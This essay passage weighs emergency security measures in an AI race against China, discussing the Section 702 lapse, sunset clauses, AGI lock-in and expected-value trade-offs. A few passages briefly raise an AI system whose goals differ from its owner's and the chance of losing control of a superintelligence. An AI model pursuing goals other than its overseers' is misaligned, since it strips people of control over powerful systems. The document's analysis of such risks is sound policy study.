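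The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one that Trump had demanded, so Congress settled for a stopgap of less than two weeks (Michigan Public, 2026). At the end of the month it agreed on another 45 days, which passed the House by 261 to 111 (WYSU, 2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for the law collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

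The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress a month after the lapse.

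Some senators had already looked for a way around the lapse. On 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to urge Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If the courts accepted such an order, the president could keep much of a power that Congress had allowed to expire.

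Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improved the prospects for a warrant requirement, so supporters of the existing law, Section 702, want to renew it before the new members arrive. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that next year would produce "a very different 702". Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 organisations opposing the plan. By mid-November negotiators still hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

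Section 702 is good evidence that a sunset clause can constrain a government, because a president and the leaders of his party wanted a clean renewal and couldn't get one. But the clause also fell short. Collection continued after the permission ended, and the agencies still hold what they collected. EPIC's *FISA Sec. 702 myth vs.reality one pager* (2026), a privacy group's campaign sheet, says the government now wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on data it buys from brokers. A stricter clause would stop collection on the sunset date and require agencies to delete the data.

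### A larger majority for each renewal

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule, designed with terrorist attacks in mind, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could use emergency powers for a week or two without the legislature's approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for about two months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a majority can approve the first extension but later ones need 60%.

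The rising thresholds are meant to stop a governing party from exploiting an emergency indefinitely. Ackerman reasoned that in a real and continuing disaster, most of the opposition would still vote for the powers, but that as the danger faded, a growing minority could end them.

Past votes suggest that Ackerman's rule would matter. In May 2011 the House extended the Patriot Act's temporary provisions by 250 to 153, or 62%, far less than the rule would have required almost ten years after the attacks. The House vote on Section 702 in April 2026 reached 70%, also short of the final threshold. In France, only 66 deputies voted for or against the renewal of May 2016, and 46 of them, also 70%, supported it, so the rule would have ended the emergency after six months. But two months later a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and deputies renewed the emergency by 489 to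 26, or 95%, which would have met even the final threshold.

A determined fifth of the legislature could also end a power that the country still needed, or trade its votes for something unrelated. A government can avoid the rule by putting emergency powers into ordinary law, as France did in 2017. American controls on AI companies already rest on contracts, voluntary accords and ordinary statutes. A rule that applied only to declared emergencies would not cover most of them, so Congress would have to require the rising majorities for particular powers, such as access to Americans' data.

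### A threat without an end date

Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency powers rise and fall with the danger works best when everyone can tell that the danger has fallen. A war usually ends with a surrender or a treaty, but terrorism doesn't. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with no expiry date. Presidents of both parties later used the authorisation against groups that didn't exist in 2001.

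*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, suggests why a long threat is worse than a short one. It considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. A sunset clause can end a legal power, but it doesn't remove the trained staff, the equipment or the public's suspicions, which have more time to build up in a contest that lasts decades.

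An AI race could be even harder to declare over. Experts already disagree about the size of the American lead, and the intelligence agencies that would help to measure it might lose powers if they found it was large. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a condition in advance for ending the powers, such as a verified agreement with Beijing, and having a body outside the agencies judge whether it had been met. Even a clear victory might not end the case for emergency powers. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the owner would want to stop anyone from building a second, and officials could justify watching researchers and chips for as long as someone might build one.

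AI could also weaken the checks that have ended emergency powers in the past. The army released Milligan because it obeyed the Court. Indira Gandhi left office after losing an election, and Britain scrapped its identity cards partly to save the cost of the clerks. Surveillance that runs on software is much cheaper to keep, and a government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders has less to fear if they refuse. The government could also use AI to watch people campaigning against renewal, including members of Congress. The FBI kept files on legislators under J. Edgar Hoover, and a legislator who fears what is in their file may not vote freely when the powers come up for renewal.

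AI could also help overseers, since an inspector with a capable model could check every search an agency made, which no human staff could do. But inspections, sunset clauses and rising majorities work only while the executive needs something that the courts or the legislature can withhold, such as money, legal authority or the cooperation of its own employees. Vetting laboratory staff doesn't remove that dependence, and a surveillance programme removes it only if officials can use it to intimidate their overseers. A government that commanded a superintelligence and no longer needed its employees could ignore a sunset clause.

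## Whether losing an AI race to an autocracy would be permanent

Advocates of racing use "losing" to mean several very different outcomes, most of which could be reversed. This matters because someone can accept that security measures do lasting damage at home and still favour them, believing that losing to an autocracy would do irreversible damage.

### Four ways to lose

1. A temporary lead. The rival has the best models for some months or years. The Soviet Union was ahead in space when it launched the first satellite in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon twelve years later.
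2. The spread of the rival's norms and products. Other countries run on its AI and follow its rules. Changing supplier later is expensive but possible. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to strip equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei out of their 5G networks by the end of 2027.
3. Domination. The rival can dictate to other states. The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for more than forty years. It sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks and the communist governments fell.
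4. Lock-in, meaning a political order that nobody, inside or outside, can change for a very long time. No government has achieved this so far.

Arguments for racing often give evidence for one of these outcomes and warn of another. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are close to the frontier and sell well abroad, and China might at some point take a temporary lead. But Anthropic calls this an "authoritarian triumph", and many of its reasons for fearing it concern automated repression and the military balance. Its most concrete example is Mythos, its own model capable of hacking. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a serious loss, and any stolen secrets could not have been recovered, but Beijing would have gained a head start rather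 than permanent rule over anyone.

Altman combines two outcomes when he warns that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power, since a government can entrench itself at home without ruling anyone abroad. Aschenbrenner argues that an autocracy with superintelligence could both dominate other countries and make its rule permanent, but he assumes that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage.

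### How a lead could become domination

Amodei thinks a country without powerful AI might be as helpless against one that has it as mice at war with humans. He argues that the weaker country's defences, such as its own drones and AI to repel hackers, would work only if its AI were about as capable as the attacker's, and he worries that it might never catch up. Each generation of AI can help design and train the next, so the leader's advantage could keep growing by itself.

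Such a lead can grow even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival stays seven months behind and some useful measure of AI ability doubles every seven months. The rival's AI is then half as capable as the leader's. If research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same seven-month delay leaves the rival with less than 1% of the leader's ability.

Another objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can always threaten to use them. Amodei isn't sure that this threat would still deter an attacker with powerful AI, which might find and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. The attacker might also take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, without giving that country's government an obvious moment to retaliate.

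The most speculative part of Amodei's case is the argument that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time, because a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Nuclear powers would also have a strong incentive to fix weaknesses as they learned of them. Amodei accepts that the deterrent may hold but considers the stakes too high to rely on it, which is a reason to take permanent defeat seriously but doesn't show that it is likely.

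The leading country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by outgrowing all the others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post it describes as speculative. In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger.

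The post models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and k is such that the larger group's output would become infinite after 30 years (in reality, physical limits would stop it earlier). The larger group's output is 1.5 times the smaller group's at the start, 2.5 times after 20 years, six times after 27 years and 16 times after 29 years.

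Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that point, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It applies the same reasoning to China, especially if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-up.

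Forethought finds another objection fairly convincing, that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. They can train their models on the answers of the leader's models, hire or bribe its staff, and take its robots apart. The leader's own companies would also help them. For example, an American AI company could earn a lot by showing German factories how to build better robots, but Germany would then have those robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking many profitable sales.

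A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that copying will get much harder once AI does the research. No human would know the important secrets, so none could leak them, and a foreign government couldn't place a human spy in a laboratory staffed by software. This is plausible for research secrets but less so for physical products, which a buyer can still take apart.

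An autocracy may be better than a democracy at forbidding its companies to sell their best AI abroad. But if China kept its best AI at home, it would lose the influence that comes from selling it. People who fear both that the world will come to depend on Chinese AI and that China will outgrow the world are worried about two conflicting strategies, selling AI abroad and keeping it at home.

### How dictatorships have ended

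Even a dictatorship that dominated the world might not last. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asks whether the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell because such governments can't last or because of luck. He distinguishes totalitarian rulers, who try to remake human nature, from authoritarian ones, who mostly want to stay in power.

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious abroad. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Neither regime was in danger while it was starving millions of people, but both softened under new leaders. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private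 hands, and Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of control. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it could no longer be sustained.

New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and eventually falls dangerously far behind. Caplan infers that totalitarianism would be much more stable if no free countries were left, because regimes would have no freer country to envy or fall behind.

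Wider evidence supports his emphasis on insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention only 16. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that more than half of the collapses of dictatorships since the Second World War led to another dictatorship.

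Dictatorships already seem to last longer than they used to. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that the typical one ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but for nearly 25 years after 2000. It attributes part of the increase to digital surveillance. Another likely reason is that many of the weakest dictatorships fell around the end of the Cold War, leaving the tougher ones.

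The CCP has ruled China since 1949, longer than the Communists ruled the Soviet Union. By Caplan's definition, China has been authoritarian, not totalitarian, since Deng's reforms, and he thinks authoritarian governments can safely let their people see the outside world because they deliver reasonable prosperity. The record of past dictatorships is therefore less reassuring about China than about a new Stalin. But even a government that lasts 100 years isn't necessarily permanent, and Chinese politics has changed enormously since 1949 under the same ruling party.

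### How AI could remove the endings

Caplan did not think better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. Governments after Stalin had kept whole countries in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real danger to them came from party members who hid their doubts. He worried more about brain scans that could expose such doubts, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that would let a dictator live forever.

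AI surveillance could do some of what Caplan expected from brain scans. Amodei thinks it might identify opponents who have never voiced their disagreement. If it worked on officials as well as ordinary citizens, a ruler could remove a future Gorbachev decades before he came to power. No system can do this reliably today, and a party that expelled everyone its software flagged would lose many loyal and competent people.

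*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed account of lock-in. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible for a sufficiently powerful institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Past rulers couldn't do this because people die, change their minds and reinterpret the instructions they inherit. With AGI, an institution could store many identical copies of an AI system that understands what the founders wanted, and repair any that become corrupted. Unlike a written constitution, this system could rule on cases the founders never imagined.

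Such an institution could escape each of the usual endings:

- Succession. An AI does not age, and if its goals start to drift, other copies can detect this and restore the original.
- Splits in the elite. AI systems with the same goals could replace the generals and ministers who carry out most coups.
- Revolt. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd.
- Foreign pressure. AI can't remove this by itself. The institution needs either domination of the world or defences that no other state can overcome.

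Finnveden and his co-authors assume that engineers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. A dictator who handed his army, police and succession to AI would depend entirely on its loyalty. If the AI had other goals, his regime might not survive the handover, although what followed could be even worse for everyone else.

Rulers would also have to want lock-in enough to arrange it. Caplan points out that the Soviet leadership could probably have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job in 1985, and that Mao could have had Deng killed. Neither step needed new technology. A ruler may not care what happens centuries after his death, and may hesitate to create an institution that could overrule him while he is alive.

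Even people who take lock-in seriously are unsure about it. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and describes his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* later supplied much of the missing technical detail, but the harder problem is still how anyone would get enough power to establish a locked-in institution. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) thinks AI could help a regime gain military dominance, carry out surveillance and manage succession, but still considers it unlikely that one totalitarian power will rule the world. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published the piece, ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because stable totalitarianism would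 take "multiple unlikely steps".

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case of one country alone having a weapon that looked decisive is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted about four years. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In September 1949, days before Truman announced the Soviet test, CIA analysts still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

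Stalin moved quickly because, as Caplan notes, he made the bomb the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. Spies also helped, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the American plutonium bomb. The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington less control than it might have expected. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, about 50 of them.

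The case is encouraging, but it differs from AI in two ways. An atomic bomb doesn't help its owner design a better one, so nuclear weapons could not produce a runaway advantage. American leaders also chose not to exploit their monopoly fully. Some people urged them to be more aggressive, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. If Stalin had held the monopoly, he might have had fewer scruples.

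### How quickly rivals catch up

Measurements of public models don't show the leaders in AI pulling away, even though AI now does a good deal of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from late 2026, of up to nine months, are close to that average. If AI easily produced runaway advantages, the gap should already be widening.

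Stanford University's AI Index makes the gap look even smaller. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. Business Today (2026) quotes the Index's finding that American and Chinese models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", whereas Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The Index and Epoch AI measure capability differently, so they can disagree about who is ahead.

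Estimates of the gap in months between Chinese and American models also depend on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing the Chinese model with the next American model below or above it makes the gap look too long or too short. He prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

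Methods and models also spread beyond the two leading countries. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. In 2008 Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep a monopoly for long enough to "realign world politics", because he expected modern communications to spread the discovery.

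None of this rules out a runaway advantage later. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the public gap may understate the real one. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the feedback Amodei describes has begun, though a doubling of speed is far from an explosion. A seven-month gap would matter much more if AI ability doubled every few weeks. But the current gap is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

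A permanent Chinese victory would also require China to build a lead that compounds, not just reach the frontier. If Anthropic is right that an advantage in chips compounds into a durable lead, the United States and its allies are much more likely than China to gain a runaway advantage in the next few years. China could overtake them for a few months with a new method, but it would struggle to stay ahead without enough chips to exploit it. Advocates of racing can't easily argue both that computing power decides the race and that a brief Chinese lead would settle it.

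Anthropic's view that the contest has no finish line suggests that losing would be less final, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first wins forever. Anthropic could reply that democracies might lose ground that becomes ever harder to recover, without any single moment of defeat. But democracies would then have repeated chances to respond, and a temporary setback would not justify the extreme measures that a permanent defeat might.

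### What China wants from other countries

The rest of the world would be permanently defeated only if the Chinese government also wanted to rule it, and scholars disagree about Beijing's aims. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan analysed official articles and speeches and concluded that China's foreign aims are limited and that its leaders care mainly about stability at home. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also relied on party documents for *The Long Game* (2021) but concluded that Beijing wants to displace the United States, first in Asia and then in the world.

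Even in Doshi's more alarming view, China aims to replace American global leadership, which falls well short of governing American citizens. The clearest exception to these limited aims is Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people that Beijing claims as its own and hasn't ruled out taking by force. Chinese domination could end Taiwan's self-government, whatever happened to the rest of the world. A Chinese government with much better AI might also be bolder in its other territorial disputes.

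Chinese technology can help other rulers without China dominating them. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and more so in years when they faced unrest. The buyers choose these systems for their own purposes, and a new government can stop using them.

A country's present aims are weak evidence of what it would do with unprecedented power. A government that cared only about its own survival might still want to stop every other country from building a superintelligence that could threaten it, which would require extensive control over them. Caplan's account suggests another motive, because free and prosperous countries make officials in repressive ones doubt their own system. That motive is weaker for a government that can offer its people prosperity, as China's has for decades.

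Beijing could also use AI to make its rule at home permanent and leave everyone else alone. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism is perhaps the default outcome within China, and he fears a world like George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers repress their own people and none can defeat the others. People without powerful AI of their own would find it very difficult to overthrow such governments.

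Lock-in inside China would be a catastrophe for more than a billion people, but it is a weak argument for racing. The CCP needs only good enough AI, not the world's best, to repress people who have none, and at the present pace Chinese companies could build that within about a year of their American rivals. An American victory would prevent lock-in inside China only if the US then permanently kept the necessary chips or models from Beijing, or forced it to change how it governs. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their worst uses of AI, but that would take much more than being first, because the democracies would have to keep up the pressure for as long as the CCP remained in power.

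### If a democracy wins and someone captures it

Lock-in would work the same way in any country. A runaway advantage would grow in the United States as it would in China, an AI that could preserve one ruler's goals could preserve any ruler's, and automated soldiers would obey an American president who had ended free elections as readily as they would obey the CCP. If a Chinese victory could be permanent for these reasons, so could an American victory followed by a coup or a gradual seizure of power.

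The economic route might suit a captured democracy best. Forethought doubts that today's United States would block its own companies' exports in order to outgrow its allies, because competing businesses would resist and the policy would offend many Americans' values. It thinks this would be much easier for a small group that had staged a coup and had obedient AI running the government and much of the economy.

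Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the CCP, among the powers he worries about, and compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. He still wants to arm them, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. China already lacks free elections, while a would-be autocrat in the United States would first have to defeat its courts, voters and officials. An American victory would therefore probably be less likely than a Chinese one to end in permanent autocracy, but how much less depends on how well those American institutions survive the race.

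A democratic victory could make a later totalitarian takeover worse by leaving no independent countries to oppose it. Caplan thought that any world government would probably begin democratically but might later become totalitarian, with no free countries left to put pressure on it or offer a better example. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if only one country remained.

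Caplan admitted that these figures were guesswork, and he made them long before frontier AI. But his reasoning still applies to a coalition of democracies with a decisive advantage. If the coalition used that advantage to stop rivals from attacking and then left them independent, a member whose government was captured would still have neighbours that could shelter its dissidents and show its officials another way to live. Bringing every country under a single government would remove the safeguard he considered most important.

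## Weighing a damaged democracy against defeat

Someone who accepts that security measures would do lasting damage at home can still reply that losing to an autocracy would be worse. This is probably true of the worst kinds of defeat, since an America with secret laboratories and broad surveillance would still be much freer than one that took orders from Beijing. But it doesn't follow that a democracy should adopt the measures, because it might win without them.

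### A calculation with invented numbers

A small model makes the trade-off clearer. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let victory by an intact democracy be worth 1, victory by a damaged one *d*, and defeat *a*. Security measures raise the chance of winning from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The expected value of each policy is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

- Without the measures: *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*a*
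- With the measures: *p*₁*d* + (1 − *p*₁)*a*

The measures pay only if *p*₁(*d* − *a*) is greater than *p*₀(1 − *a*).

Suppose the measures raise the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. Let an intact victory be worth 1 and a victory with the measures be worth *d*. If defeat is worth 0, the measures raise expected value only if *d* exceeds 0.75, meaning they preserve more than three quarters of the value of victory. If defeat is worth −1, as bad as an intact victory is good, *d* need only exceed 0.5.

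Now suppose that defeat is worth 0 and a damaged democracy 0.6. Winning with the measures is far better than losing, yet adopting them lowers the expected value from 0.6 to 0.48. The measures reduce the value of victories that the country would have won anyway, and the extra victories don't make up for that loss.

The result depends heavily on how bad defeat is and how much the measures help:

| Value of defeat | Minimum *d* if the chance of winning rises from 60% to 80% | Minimum *d* if it rises from 60% to 61% |
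|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (perhaps a temporary Chinese lead) | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.93 |

At −3, the larger boost is worth having even if victory preserves almost nothing. This is roughly Bessent's position that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. But even when defeat would be terrible, a measure that barely helps is worth taking only if it does very little damage. Mass surveillance probably helps too little to justify its damage, since a shortage of chips, not data, holds China back. Vetting the people who handle model weights may help more and does much less damage.

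The damage might also be temporary. Let *r* be the probability that the country reverses the measures and undoes all their damage, and suppose a victory is otherwise worth only 0.3. Then *d* becomes *r* + 0.3(1 − *r*). With the larger boost, *r* must exceed about 0.64 if defeat is worth 0, or about 0.29 if defeat is worth −1.

The two sides can agree that a Chinese victory would be worse than victory by a damaged American democracy and still disagree about the measures. People who favour them tend to think that defeat would be catastrophic and the damage reversible. Critics tend to doubt that the measures would help much or that the government would give them up. Past emergencies provide some evidence on whether the damage can be reversed, but the record is mixed. They provide much less evidence on how bad defeat would be, which depends on whether losing means a few bad years or permanent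 rule by an autocracy.

A democracy may not recover fully when an emergency power ends, because the power can still serve as a precedent. During the Civil War, Lincoln argued that military arrests would not permanently deprive Americans of their liberties, just as taking emetics during an illness would not give a man a lasting taste for them. Americans did recover those liberties. But as the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff points out in *The Ethics of Emergency*, Franklin Roosevelt's government cited Lincoln's military commissions when it tried German saboteurs in 1942, and they served as a precedent again after the September 11 attacks.

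### Loss of control, war and the rival's response

The model has only two outcomes, winning and losing, but a country could also build a superintelligence and lose control of it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it.

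Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped run the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Katzke and Futerman's example, anyone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance should want the United States to hold back, provided China would keep control of its own system.

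Security measures could change this risk in either direction. Better protection against theft might give the leading developer time for safety work, but a secret project would have fewer outside critics to notice its mistakes. Even a small increase in the risk could outweigh the gain from a better chance of winning. Suppose that defeat is worth 0 and *d* is 0.9, so the measures raise the expected value from 0.6 to 0.72. If they also add a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth −10, the expected value falls to about 0.51.

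Comparing a damaged democracy with defeat also leaves out the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country that tries to keep a superintelligence project secure. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up. If security is good enough to stop them, they may become desperate enough to attack the project before it succeeds. One heavily guarded site is also easier to destroy than many scattered ones.

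The rival can also respond with measures of its own. If Beijing reacted to an American crash programme by pooling China's chips, the American chance of winning might fall from 0.8 back to 0.6. The programme would then have caused damage at home without improving the odds. Advocates who assume China won't respond are likely to overestimate the benefit.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Expected values also leave out the possibility that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes. The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended strict moral limits but allowed an exception for catastrophe. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a "supreme emergency" justified Britain's deliberate bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory was a real prospect, though he still considered the bombing gravely immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia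 of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, his exception covered the bombing only until roughly the end of 1941. He considered the later attacks on German cities simply wrong, along with the atomic bombings of Japan.

Walzer would allow killing civilians only when the danger is both imminent and horrifying, and he later wrote that nothing less than a threat to "the ongoingness of the community" could justify it. An AI race doesn't meet this standard at present, because the United States is ahead and a permanent Chinese victory would take several further steps, none of them certain. The standard may be too strict for security measures, though. Reading people's messages is a much smaller wrong than killing them, so a smaller danger might justify it.

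Advocates of racing could object that waiting until the danger was imminent would be too late, because protecting model weights against the most capable states may take years of research. This is a good reason to start that research early, but it does little to justify monitoring the population early, since software can search existing records at short notice.

The bombing also shows how such exceptions can go wrong in practice. In August 1941 a British analysis of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The raids were therefore doing little to prevent defeat when Walzer's case for them was strongest. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after 1941, when by his own account it was no longer justified.

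Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects the supreme emergency exception altogether. He argues that leaders always have morally better alternatives, which are often better strategy too. That is a strong claim, but the advice to look for alternatives first is sound. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer and considers the exception tightly limited.

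An enemy might claim the exception too, a possibility that Jeremy Waldron considers in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, Beijing could call that a supreme emergency and use it to justify sabotage or an attack. Walzer can't easily reply that only free countries qualify, because he holds that illiberal communities may also fight for their survival, a view that Sorell (2013) discusses in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*. People who race for the sake of freedom need a narrower principle that protects free institutions and not just whatever state contains them.

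### Ignatieff's lesser evil

Ignatieff allows exceptions well short of supreme emergency but attaches conditions to them. He developed his view in lectures after the September 11 attacks and published it as *The Lesser Evil* in 2004. In the opening chapter, *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, he argues that neither rights nor necessity should automatically take priority. A democracy may sometimes have to violate a right to protect itself, but the violation remains an evil even when it is necessary.

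Ignatieff sets four conditions. Officials must recognise that they are doing wrong, show that it is necessary, try everything else first, and justify it publicly. The last condition matters most for AI. The secret bulk collection of phone records would have failed it. Ignatieff accepts some secrecy, but only if the decision to keep a secret is itself public. The government could keep a model's weights secret on those terms, but unpublished rules for deciding which companies may release models would be much harder to defend.

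In a later chapter, *Liberty and Armageddon*, Ignatieff describes what losing to terrorists would look like. He imagines a country that survives repeated attacks behind sealed borders, with constant identity checks and detention camps, but whose people lose what he calls "our identity as free peoples". The self-defeat argument rests on the same idea, that a country can lose without being conquered. But a rival state with superintelligence, unlike terrorists, could also conquer the country, so a democracy in an AI race has to guard against both kinds of defeat.

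In a review of Ignatieff's book, the British philosopher Eve Garrard (2005) wrote that democratic self-defence can seem "self-defeating" because it requires violence, secrecy and the loss of rights. She agreed with most of his practical advice but not with his claim that an act can be wrong even when we ought to do it. In her view, we have many moral duties, none of which always comes first, and an act that is right on balance isn't evil, although we may deeply regret it.

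The dispute can affect how a government treats the people its measures harm. If a justified measure still wrongs them, the government owes them something afterwards. If the measure is simply right, officials may feel they owe nothing, though on Garrard's view they should still keep the harm as small as possible.

### The suicide pact

Defenders of emergency measures often say that the Constitution is not a suicide pact. The phrase comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in a case with much lower stakes than national survival. In 1946 Arthur Terminiello, a far-right speaker, addressed more than 800 people in a Chicago auditorium while a hostile crowd outside threw bricks and broke about 28 windows. A court fined him $100 for disorderly conduct, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction 5–4 in 1949. The National Constitution Center's *Terminiello v. Chicago* reproduces the dissent,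 in which Jackson warned that without some practical wisdom the Court would turn the Bill of Rights "into a suicide pact".

Jackson wanted to let a city punish one speaker, after an open trial, for helping to start a riot. He stressed that Illinois hadn't censored Terminiello beforehand or tried to suppress his ideas. This is very different from secret surveillance of people who have done nothing. Jackson had also dissented from the 1944 ruling against Japanese Americans, so he didn't think fear for the country's survival settled every case.

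Jacob Sullum, in the magazine Reason, calls the phrase a rhetorical flourish rather than a logical argument, and notes that the Court has repeatedly rejected the view behind it. The phrase still has a sound point behind it, because a constitution that made self-defence impossible would soon protect nobody's rights, so very few rights can be worth keeping whatever the consequences. But people who use the phrase assume that keeping a particular right would be suicidal, which is usually the point in dispute. In the AI debate, they still have to show that refusing the measure would make defeat much more likely.

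### Rights that may not be traded

Some people object to any such weighing. On their view, a right limits what the government may do to a person, even when violating it would benefit everyone else. Kant held that some moral rules have no exceptions. For someone who agrees with him about a particular right, *d* is irrelevant, because a higher chance of winning can't justify violating that right.

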